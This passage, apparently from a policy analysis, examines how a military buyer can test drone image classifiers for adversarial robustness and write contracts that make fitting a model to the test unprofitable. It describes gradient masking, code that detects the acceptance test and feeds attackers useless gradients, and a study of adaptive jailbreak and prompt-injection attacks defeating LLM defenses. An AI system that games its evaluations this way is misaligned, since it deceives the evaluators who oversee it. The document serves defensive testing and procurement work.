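None of these precautions reveals whether the model was fitted to the attack. Suppose a contractor has trained its classifier to mask its gradients from PGD. Across all the images the drone might take, the classifier is 62% accurate under the 20-step attack and 20% accurate under an attack that uses no gradients. If the contract names PGD at 8/255, the classifier will pass on about 97% of the secret sets the buyer could draw, even with hidden labels, fresh pictures, a single attempt and a pass-or-fail report. The contractor could also predict the score to within a point or two, so comparing the prediction with the result wouldn't raise suspicion.

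Hiding the test conditions as well as the images helps somewhat more than hiding the images alone, since a classifier that relies on the background may fail in a new region. But gradient masking can make a weak defense look just as robust in the new region.

Secret drone images are expensive because someone has to fly the aircraft, park the vehicles and label the results. Running another attack on images the buyer already has takes only computing time. Once the buyer has enough images to keep random error small, it will usually learn more from five different attacks on 2,000 images than from PGD alone on 10,000.

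## Independent attackers

Somebody would still have chosen those five attacks, and any the buyer held back from the contractor, before seeing the classifier. An independent attacker is a team outside the contractor's control that is free to choose its own attacks. It starts from the delivered product, tries an attack, studies why it worked or failed, and changes the attack.

When the contractor multiplies the drone classifier's raw scores by 100 to make PGD's gradients vanish, a prepared list of attacks exposes this only if it includes one that the multiplication doesn't affect. A person with the code notices that the gradient is zero on most images, finds the extra line and removes it before attacking. The same person would probably also find code that recognizes the acceptance test and returns useless gradients. An attack designed or tuned against one particular defense is called adaptive.

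### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent measurement of what this freedom adds. It reports attacks on 12 language model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce harmful material it should refuse. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

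Nasr and colleagues had four methods for finding attacks: following gradients, training a second model to propose attacks, running an evolutionary search, and asking people. For each defense, they picked the method they thought most likely to work and tuned it.

| How the defense works | Defenses | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds wording around the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% on each |
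| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every attempt on Data Sentinel, 95% on MELON |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show how much a fixed test can miss. A standard benchmark's static attacks, which are the same for every defense, succeeded against these two defenses about 1% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

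The defenses in the second row most closely resemble a product trained for the drone clause. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the benchmark's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign and every time against Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues compare this failure to that of image models trained against fixed or weak attacks. They consider training more effective when it searches for a new attack at every step, as PGD training does, but only against the kind of attack it searches for. A drone classifier trained that way should therefore resist noise within 8/255 better than MetaSecAlign resisted the adaptive search.

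These 12 defenses aren't a random sample, and their tests differ too much to rank the defenses against each other. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much work it would take.

More than 500 people played the attacker in their red-teaming contest. On a selected subset of the defenses and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. But the 100% is a collective score, so a problem counted as solved if even one contestant solved it. If each of 500 contestants had an independent 1% chance of beating a defense, at least one would succeed 99% of the time, while a team of five equally skilled people would succeed 5% of the time.

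A drone buyer may not need a large group of attackers. As Nasr and colleagues point out, simple algorithms break image defenses far better than people working by hand, and people contribute by adapting the code. A few people who are good at that can cause many errors in an image classifier.

### What the attacker gets to work with

The buyer has to decide how much the attacker may see. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients and inspect every layer. An attacker with only the outputs has to learn by sending in pictures, which is easier if the model returns a score for each label than if it returns only the winning label. Knowing the design also helps. MELON runs a model twice and compares the results. The adaptive search beat it 76% of the time without any information about this design, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues let the search use the published description and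 code.

By Kerckhoffs's rule, the attackers in an acceptance test should usually have full access to the classifier, including its weights. Access to the weights also partly makes up for the short test, since an enemy who captures a drone can study it for years and the test lasts only a few weeks. If the contractor objects that the weights are its most valuable property, the buyer can have the attackers work only on the buyer's computers. A second test in which the attackers see only the classifier's outputs is still useful, because it gives some idea of how the classifier would fare against an enemy who never captures a drone.

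Computing time rarely limits the testing of an image classifier. The most thorough test by Scionis and colleagues would take 24 million passes through the model for the drone clause's 2,000 images. At an assumed 1,000 passes a second, one processor would finish in under seven hours. Skilled people's time is the main expense, so the buyer should set the number of working days and provide plenty of processors.

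The choice between digital and physical attacks is harder because a digital attack can exaggerate the danger, as RAND's pasted patches did, while a physical trial can miss a real weakness if the light is poor or the printer gets the colors wrong. It is cheaper to let the team search digitally for the worst weakness it can find, then print or build only the attacks that an enemy could plausibly carry out.

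### DARPA's attempt to build an attack team

The Pentagon has no established team that tests AI in the field by attacking it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) solicited research proposals to create one. Companies would develop attacks and combine them into a toolkit, which a government team would use against recently developed military systems. Each of the two planned nine-month exercises has four one-week experiments. The attackers would try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal in the first exercise, and to make helicopter-style drones fail their missions in the second.

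In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, program manager Nathaniel Bastian argues that testers have focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the scenery, the sensors, the data links or the data used for retraining. SABER lets its attackers target any of these, as long as the attack affects the AI. For example, they may hack in to steal the model's weights, but they may not simply take over the steering.

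The solicitation gave the attackers no passwords or weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds the exercises will try several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. DARPA doesn't limit the attackers' computing power but measures how much they use. The program doesn't build defenses, but the attackers will share what they learn with the teams whose systems they attack.

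DARPA scores the attackers with a formula:

$$\mathrm{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The θs are weights that DARPA chooses for each exercise. A higher score means a better attack. The figures below are invented.

| Attack | P | T | C | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% of the weight on P |
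| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devastating but slow and expensive | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Mild but quick and cheap | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| None at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

With equal weights, a team that attempted no attack would outscore one that nearly stopped the vehicle. DARPA can avoid this by putting most of the weight on performance, and it designed the score to track its attackers' progress, not to decide whether to accept products. A buyer should treat time and cost as limits on the attacker and judge the product by how the attack affects its accuracy.

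DARPA awarded at least three contracts in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported BAE Systems' award in February. BidPulsar, a website that republishes contract notices, lists a $4.7 million contract to Lockheed Martin, dated February 1. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. The solicitation allows four months of preparation before the first exercise, so if DARPA counts those months from these contracts, the exercise began between June and September 2026. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results by early October. The program's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, still describes the operational risks as largely unknown.

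SABER's attackers are writing a new toolkit by hand, whereas Mystic Depot, the Pentagon's planned testing system, is also meant to include automated red-teaming.

### The precedent in cybersecurity

American operational testing already uses attackers who are free to choose their methods against computer networks, usually in two stages. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work openly with the people who run the system and list its weaknesses. In the adversarial assessment that follows, a certified red team plays the enemy while a military unit uses and defends the system, and evaluators record how the attacks affect the unit's mission. DARPA calls the Pentagon's guidelines for this kind of testing well established.

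The two stages would suit the drone classifier. One team could spend two weeks with the weights and the contractor's engineers. A second team could then try to fool real drones with real operators watching the screens, since the operators may notice that a truck has vanished. The precedent applies poorly to repairs, however. Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software without disturbing the rest, but fixing a classifier usually means retraining it, which can weaken it against attacks it used to resist.

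The office that would oversee such tests has shrunk. Partly because the M16 had malfunctioned in Vietnam, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in combat conditions. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered deep cuts to its staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, counted the office's authorized civilian posts before and after the cuts.

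| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources differ on the size of the original cut. In a critical letter posted on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, members of Congress cite GAO for a drop from 126 posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports a loss of nearly 100. The higher figure may include posts that the table leaves out.

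The cyber program has recovered almost completely, which helps anyone hoping to extend its methods to AI. The groups that know about aircraft and ground vehicles have not recovered as fully. Staff told GAO that they were overseeing more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

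DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in fiscal year 2025, and a drone classifier might not be on it. According to the letter on the U.S. Senate website, the list in February 2026 included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding. A program manager who buys AI through this route may have to find an attacker without DOT&E's help.

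### When the attacker finds nothing

Nasr and colleagues write that a test can never prove a defense robust and can only fail to prove it broken. How much comfort a buyer should take from a failed attack depends on how good the attackers were. Suppose experience suggests a 60% chance that a classifier like this one has a serious weakness. If a team that would find such a weakness 70% of the time reports nothing, the chance that one exists falls to

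$$\frac{0.6\times 0.3}{0.6\times 0.3+0.4}\approx 31\%$$

| Chance that the team finds an existing weakness | Chance of a weakness if one team finds nothing | If two independent teams find nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 55% | 49% |
| 70% | 31% | 12% |
| 95% | 7% | 0.4% |

A buyer learns little from a weak team's report, and hardly more from a second weak team's. The figures in the last column are also too optimistic, because two teams that learned from the same papers will tend to miss the same flaws.

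To estimate a team's skill, the buyer could prepare ten classifiers with known faults, such as one with masked gradients and one that fails just past 8/255, and give them to the team mixed in with the real product. If the team breaks seven, its success rate on faults of that sort is probably between 35% and 93%. That range is wide, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but the estimate would still distinguish the first row of the table from the last.

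Good teams are hard to find. DARPA requires at least a SECRET clearance for SABER's exercises and expects attackers to work on site, which makes it difficult to use a crowd like the one in Nasr and colleagues' contest. DARPA is also assembling its team from several companies, each of which may cover only one specialty. An ordinary program office will probably compete for the same people.

### Who pays, and who else the attackers work for

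If the contractor hires the attackers, they have a reason to hold back, since a team that keeps defeating its clients' products will run out of clients. The team can hold back without lying. It can use familiar attacks, work the agreed hours and truthfully report that it found nothing. Finding nothing is a normal result, so a reader of the report can't tell whether the team tried hard, except perhaps by looking at how it did on planted weaknesses.

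If the buyer pays the attackers, that problem goes away, but a program manager who has promised drones by spring doesn't want bad news either. The Army was in that position with the M16. It is safer for an office with no responsibility for the delivery date to choose the attackers, pay them and receive their report. Part of the fee could depend on results, so that attackers who make little effort earn less. That part should be based on how much the attacks reduce accuracy, not on the number of findings, because attackers paid per finding may submit many versions of the same sticker.

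Another concern is that attackers may also sell defenses. BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin both supply weapons to the Pentagon, and DARPA says that SABER's attack team will share everything it creates among its members. A company on that team learns which attacks the government has ready and how they work, so it would already know them if it later submitted its own AI for testing with the same toolkit. Procurement rules on conflicts of interest may prevent this, but a buyer should check before using the toolkit on a product from a company that helped write it.

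### From findings to a verdict

A free attacker's report might describe a pattern that hides trucks at noon, some noise that confuses buses, and a suspicion about fog. A contract needs a yes or a no. For the drone classifier, the rule could read:

> The independent attacker shall receive the weights, 500 development images and 20 working days. The classifier fails if confirmed attacks within the threat model lower its accuracy below 30% on 2,000 images that the attacker has not seen.

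The attacker develops its method on the 500 images and hands over a program or a printable pattern. The buyer's staff then run it on the 2,000, which guards against an attack that only works on a few images. A referee confirms that the change stays within the threat model and that a person would still see a truck. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand, because automatic graders are models too and attacks can fool them.

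The pass mark is 30% instead of 60% because this attacker is much stronger than 20 steps of PGD. As with held-out attacks, the buyer could set the mark using reference models, by giving the same team the same 20 days to attack them. If every reference model drops below 30%, no current product is likely to pass, and the buyer should either accept a lower mark or plan for the drone not to rely on the classifier alone.

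How to combine several findings depends on what the enemy can do. Suppose two attacks each leave the classifier 40% accurate but fool it on different images, so that it gets only 25% of the images right under both. An enemy who has broken into the data link can pick the better attack for each image, so the fair score is 25% and the classifier fails. An enemy with stickers has to choose one pattern before the drone arrives, so the fair score is the accuracy under the worst single pattern, 40%, and the classifier passes.

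Field trials need wider margins. If the drone makes 40 passes over a truck with a sticker and identifies the truck on 14, its accuracy is 35%, with a standard error of about 7.5 points. This is too imprecise to distinguish a product with 30% accuracy from one with 40%. The buyer should either fly many more passes or use the field trial only to confirm that a digital finding holds outdoors at all.

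A contractor that fails will want to repair the classifier and try again. By then it knows which attack beat it, just as it would know a held-out attack that had been revealed. The buyer should therefore give the attackers more days and let them choose their attacks again.

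## Contract terms that make overfitting unprofitable

Acceptance ends most of the buyer's rights. If attackers defeat the drone classifier a week before acceptance, the contractor doesn't get paid, but if they defeat it a week after, the contractor may keep all the money. How many of the buyer's rights survive acceptance depends largely on what the buyer wrote into the contract.

### What acceptance settles

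Most larger fixed-price supply contracts contain the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard inspection clause, *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996). It makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and whatever else the contract provides. The FAR Council's *Part 46* (2025), part of the ongoing FAR overhaul, keeps this wording. According to the law firm Wiley's guide, *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, a contract may fall under the original rules, the interim text or, eventually, the final rules, so a buyer should check which version applies.

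A latent defect is one that exists at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection can't discover. To claim that masked gradients are a latent defect, the buyer would first have to show that the classifier is defective. Under the standard clause, goods don't conform if they are defective in material or workmanship or don't meet the contract's requirements. The fitted model meets the only requirement in the drone clause. The buyer could call the model poor workmanship, but the contractor would reply that it used standard adversarial training.

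The buyer would also have to show that a reasonable inspection would have missed the weakness. The standard clause lets the government test the goods at any practicable time before acceptance, and anyone can download AutoAttack. A judge might well decide that a buyer who ran only PGD didn't inspect the defense reasonably. This becomes harder for the buyer to dispute as attack software gets cheaper and easier to use.

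A gross mistake amounting to fraud generally requires a serious misstatement that the government relied on, but no intent to deceive. A contractor that reports only its true PGD score has misstated nothing, but if its test report says the defense "resists all attacks up to 8/255", it has claimed something it never tested, and the buyer might have a case.

If an exception applies, the government can make the contractor correct or replace the product at no extra charge, or repay a fair part of the price. The last exception is the most dependable because the buyer can write it.

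### Where fraud begins

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against cheating the government on a contract. A company breaks it by knowingly submitting a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood also has to be material, which roughly means that it could influence the decision to pay. A company that breaks the law can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and an employee who brings the case can receive a share.

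No court appears to have applied the act to a model fitted to a robustness test, so the table is an estimate of how the arguments would go. The last column assumes that the contract requires the contractor to declare how it trained the model and anything it did that affects gradients.

| What the contractor did | Original drone clause | Clause with a declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained against PGD and passed | No false claim | No false claim if it declared the training |
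| Multiplied the raw scores by 100 and said nothing | Probably no false claim, because the test ran as written | False declaration |
| Added code that recognizes the test and returns useless gradients | Probably a false claim, because the tester never attacked the real model | False declaration as well |
| Reported a score it never obtained | False claim | False claim |

The practices in the second and third rows are similar but may differ legally. Multiplying the scores changes the model's real gradient, whereas code that recognizes the test gives PGD a gradient that isn't the model's.

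A buyer can also weaken its own fraud case. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing that the contractor violated a requirement, the payment is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. If an official learns that a sticker defeats the classifier and pays anyway, much as the Army accepted rifles it knew would fail, the government has probably given up most of a fraud claim over stickers.

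### What the buyer has to disclose

Procurement law has long required agencies to tell bidders which factors will decide the award and how much each one matters, but not the exact method of rating them. If robustness will help decide who wins, the buyer must state that in the solicitation. Because this duty concerns the choice of a winner, it doesn't by itself require the buyer to reveal which attacks it will run on the winner's product months later.

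Some contracts require approval of a "first article", a sample that the contractor submits before full production. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.306 Solicitation requirements* requires the solicitation to state the performance that the first article has to reach. The solicitation must also give the tests' detailed technical requirements if the contractor runs them, or state "the tests to which the first article will be subjected" if the government does.

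The less detailed wording for government tests leaves some room for held-out attacks. A solicitation could say that the government will run six attacks from four named families, within a published threat model, and leave out the algorithms and settings. The agency's lawyers would have to decide whether that adequately describes "the tests." A buyer who wants more secrecy can avoid calling the drone test a first-article test. The rule may also change. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) reports that Part 9 was in the second set of proposed rules, which the FAR Council issued on September 18.

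Keeping the attack algorithm secret gets harder after a failure, because a rejection notice must include the reasons. The buyer can give a reason such as "Accuracy fell to 22% under an attack within the threat model" without revealing the algorithm. But a contractor that disputes the rejection will ask for the algorithm, and the buyer should expect to hand it over eventually. The buyer must also send the notice promptly, or the law may treat the government as having accepted the goods. A contract that gives an independent attacker four weeks should therefore specify that acceptance waits for the result.

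### A threat model instead of an attack list

The most important change is to require resistance to a threat model and to use individual attacks only to check it. The contract would then require a stated accuracy against anything the enemy does within specified limits. If a model falls below that accuracy under an unlisted attack within those limits, it doesn't conform to the contract, and the buyer can show a defect that it couldn't show under the original clause.

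A contractor that promises a level of robust accuracy takes on more risk, and would charge for it, because nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of a large network. The buyer can limit that risk by defining failure as a confirmed attack that pushes accuracy below a stated floor, set well below the pass mark for PGD. The parties may still argue about whether a particular attack, such as a sticker, was within the agreed limits, so the contract should name a referee.

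### Declaring the attacks used in training

The contractor could also declare every attack it used to train the model, choose among versions or rehearse the test, along with the results. The tester can then pick different attacks. If the model scores much higher against the declared attacks than against the tester's, that is good evidence of overfitting.

The standard inspection clause already requires contractors to keep records of all inspections made under their quality system and to show them to the government. A company could argue that experiments during training aren't inspections, so the buyer should name them in the contract.

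In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Lieutenant Sean Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, proposes a broader record, an "AI Bill of Materials" that would accompany each model and cover its training history, any pretrained parts and the results of adversarial tests. He doesn't specifically mention attacks used in training, but the record could easily include them.

A declaration takes little work to write, but it exposes trade secrets, and the contractor may not know how another company trained the model it started from. In that case, an honest "unknown" is still useful to the tester. A contractor could make the declaration less useful by listing every attack it can download, so the declaration should state the settings and results for each one.

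### Retries and updates

A contractor that is allowed to retake a test repeatedly can pass by luck. Existing rules discourage repeated attempts only mildly. A contractor must disclose an earlier rejection when it resubmits a product, and the government may charge it for the retest. The contracting officer is supposed to discourage repeated submissions of nonconforming goods, but ordinarily has to allow a correction if there is time left in the delivery schedule.

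A contract is clearer if it fixes the number of times the contractor can take the test. Each test should use new images and at least one attack the contractor hasn't seen, because the contractor will have trained its defense against whatever beat it last time. Limiting the number of tests does mean the buyer could lose a supplier whose product needed only one more fix, and have to start the purchase again.

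The same terms should apply to updates, because retraining a classifier to recognize a new truck can undo its resistance to stickers. A pass from last year is therefore little evidence that this year's weights are robust. The contract should count any change to the weights or the image processing as a new version. The buyer could run a stored set of attacks on every version, which takes only computing time, and save the independent attackers, who are scarce, for major changes and versions whose scores move unexpectedly.

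### Money held back until the field test

A buyer can pay part of the price after the laboratory test and the rest after a trial with real drones. Part 46 allows acceptance before, at or after delivery, so the contract can also postpone acceptance until the trial ends. That preserves more of the buyer's rights, but the contractor may bear the risk of loss during the trial and will raise its price to cover that risk.

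Under Part 46, when the government conditionally accepts a product it knows is deficient, it should generally withhold at least the estimated cost of the correction plus the related profit. That is a sensible minimum for a field-test holdback too. If hardening the classifier after delivery would cost $5 million, holding back $500,000 gives the contractor little reason to do it.

The trial must include attacks. Otherwise, the vendor would get the money after a month of flights over trucks with nobody trying to fool the system, which wouldn't test robustness. Even a good trial can miss weaknesses, so it should supplement the digital test, not replace it.

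### Warranties

A warranty lets the buyer demand repairs after acceptance. Warranties are optional under Part 46, but the contracting officer has to consider how difficult it is to find defects before acceptance. Overfitting is hard to find by then, which favors a warranty. Enforcing one is harder, because soldiers who lose sight of a truck may never learn that someone attacked the classifier. The warranty should therefore apply when the government demonstrates a successful attack in a test, even if no battlefield failure has been traced to an attack.

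The warranty also depends on whether the buyer specifies the design. If the government specifies both the design and the tests, the contractor usually has to correct only bad workmanship and failures to meet the specifications. The warranty also covers the usefulness of the design if the government leaves the design to the contractor. The drone clause specifies a test but no design, so the buyer can ask for this broader warranty. Dictating the network and the training method as well would weaken the buyer's case for it.

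A narrow warranty can reduce a buyer's protection because, outside commercial purchases, a contract with an express warranty must disclaim the implied warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose. A buyer who negotiates a warranty against 20-step PGD alone could lose that broader protection in exchange for a promise the test has already confirmed.

The contractor will charge for the risk that someone invents a new attack next year. A time limit, a cap on repayment and a chance to repair the model before repaying would keep that charge down.

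Without such terms, the contractor may have little to lose after acceptance. Under Part 46, the government generally bears the loss when a defective product damages other government property. If an attack on the classifier causes a drone to crash into a fuel truck, the contractor doesn't normally pay for the truck. The rule doesn't cover commercial products or information technology, so who pays may depend on whether the buyer bought software or a whole drone. The contractor also loses this protection to the extent that its managers acted in bad faith.

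### The drone clause, rewritten

The following version is an invention too, and a lawyer would make it longer.

> (a) The classifier shall correctly label drone images altered by an adversary who has its weights. The adversary may change every color value by up to 8/255, or cover up to 1% of the image with a printed pattern. (b) The classifier passes if it correctly labels at least 60% of 2,000 unseen images under 20-step PGD, and at least 30% under every confirmed attack allowed by paragraph (a) that an independent attacker finds in 20 working days. (c) The contractor shall declare every attack used to train, select or rehearse the classifier, with settings and results, and any processing that affects gradients. (d) The contractor may submit the classifier three times. The government shall use new images and at least one new attack each time. The contractor pays for retests. (e) Any change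 to the weights or image processing creates a new version, which the government shall test before use. (f) The government shall pay two-thirds of the price when the classifier passes and one-third after a field trial that includes attacks. (g) For 24 months, acceptance is not conclusive as to paragraph (a). If a confirmed attack lowers accuracy below 30%, the contractor shall repair the classifier within 30 days or repay one-third of the price.

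Under the original clause, the contractor's engineers would train with PGD at 8/255, keep the version with the best PGD score, and stop soon after that score passed 60%. Under the new clause, they would also have to train against stickers, test against attacks that don't use gradients, and leave a margin for attacks they hadn't thought of.

Whether the company pays for that work depends on the contract price, the costs and the failure rates. Suppose the price is $15 million and, as in the earlier invented example, fitting the model to the test costs $1 million and general hardening costs $5 million. Suppose also that the independent attacker rejects a fitted model 70% of the time and a hardened one 10%, independently on each try. In the field trial, a fitted model fails 50% of the time and a hardened one 10%. This example excludes the warranty, the price of retests and any other loss after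 acceptance.

| Contract | Average profit from fitting | Average profit from hardening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original clause | $14.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Independent attacker, one try | $3.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Independent attacker, three tries | $8.9 million | $10.0 million |
| Independent attacker, five tries | $11.5 million | $10.0 million |
| Three tries, one-third held back for the field trial | $7.2 million | $9.5 million |

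Hardening is much more profitable than fitting when the vendor gets one try, but with five tries fitting is more profitable again, even though the attacker is just as good. A buyer who hires excellent attackers and then allows unlimited resubmissions wastes most of the money. With three tries, the holdback roughly doubles the advantage of hardening, from $1.1 million to $2.3 million.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but a contractor learns from failure. After the first rejection, it might harden the whole model, which is what the buyer wants, or train the model only against the attack that succeeded. The new clause will also raise bids, since they will have to cover the cost of hardening.

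### What current policy requires

Program offices have to work out most of these terms themselves. In 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. Courtney argues that, despite the directives issued since then, staff at the working level still largely lack this guidance. Each service decides for itself which attacks to test and how many samples it needs.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI-enabled systems, DoDM 5000.101, comes closest of any policy to addressing overfitting. As Courtney quotes it, the manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. That guards against a model that has memorized test images, but not against one fitted to the PGD attack. According to Courtney, neither the manual nor the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 makes adversarial red-teaming a formal phase of model testing.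 He recommends making it mandatory and basing it on NIST's published list of attack types. This would be a clear improvement, though testers would also need freedom to try attacks that aren't on the list.

The authorization act became law in December 2025. It called for a policy on AI security within 180 days and for a team to develop an assessment framework, including testing procedures. Courtney expects the framework by June 2027. His list of threats from the security section includes model tampering, model theft and prompt injection, but not altered camera images.

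Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 tells officials to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release and calls this "a primary procurement criterion". It also states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A test that gives an independent attacker 20 working days takes four weeks, which leaves about two days for everything else. The memorandum also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, such as those in a testing manual. A buyer under this pressure would do best to prepare its attacks and images before the new model comes out.

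Defense officials have shown that they can write standard contract terms for AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that Pentagon guidance on "unbiased AI" in large language models treats compliance as a material contract requirement and gives vendors 15 business days to respond to a notice of a suspected violation. The guidance doesn't cover robustness, but a similar clause making resistance to a threat model a material requirement would help the buyer in a contract dispute and under the False Claims Act.

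Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, those companies would have to report material vulnerabilities in their models within seven days and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. A covered company that discovered an attack its acceptance test had missed might have to disclose it. But the duties Vincent describes cover reporting, not how the Pentagon tests a product before paying. A contract for one drone classifier would also probably be too small to qualify.

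British and NATO policy is more general. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, calls for assurance throughout a system's life, and NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use call for testing safety, security and robustness. A contractor could broadly satisfy either with a model trained against the one attack in its contract, unless the program office asked for more.
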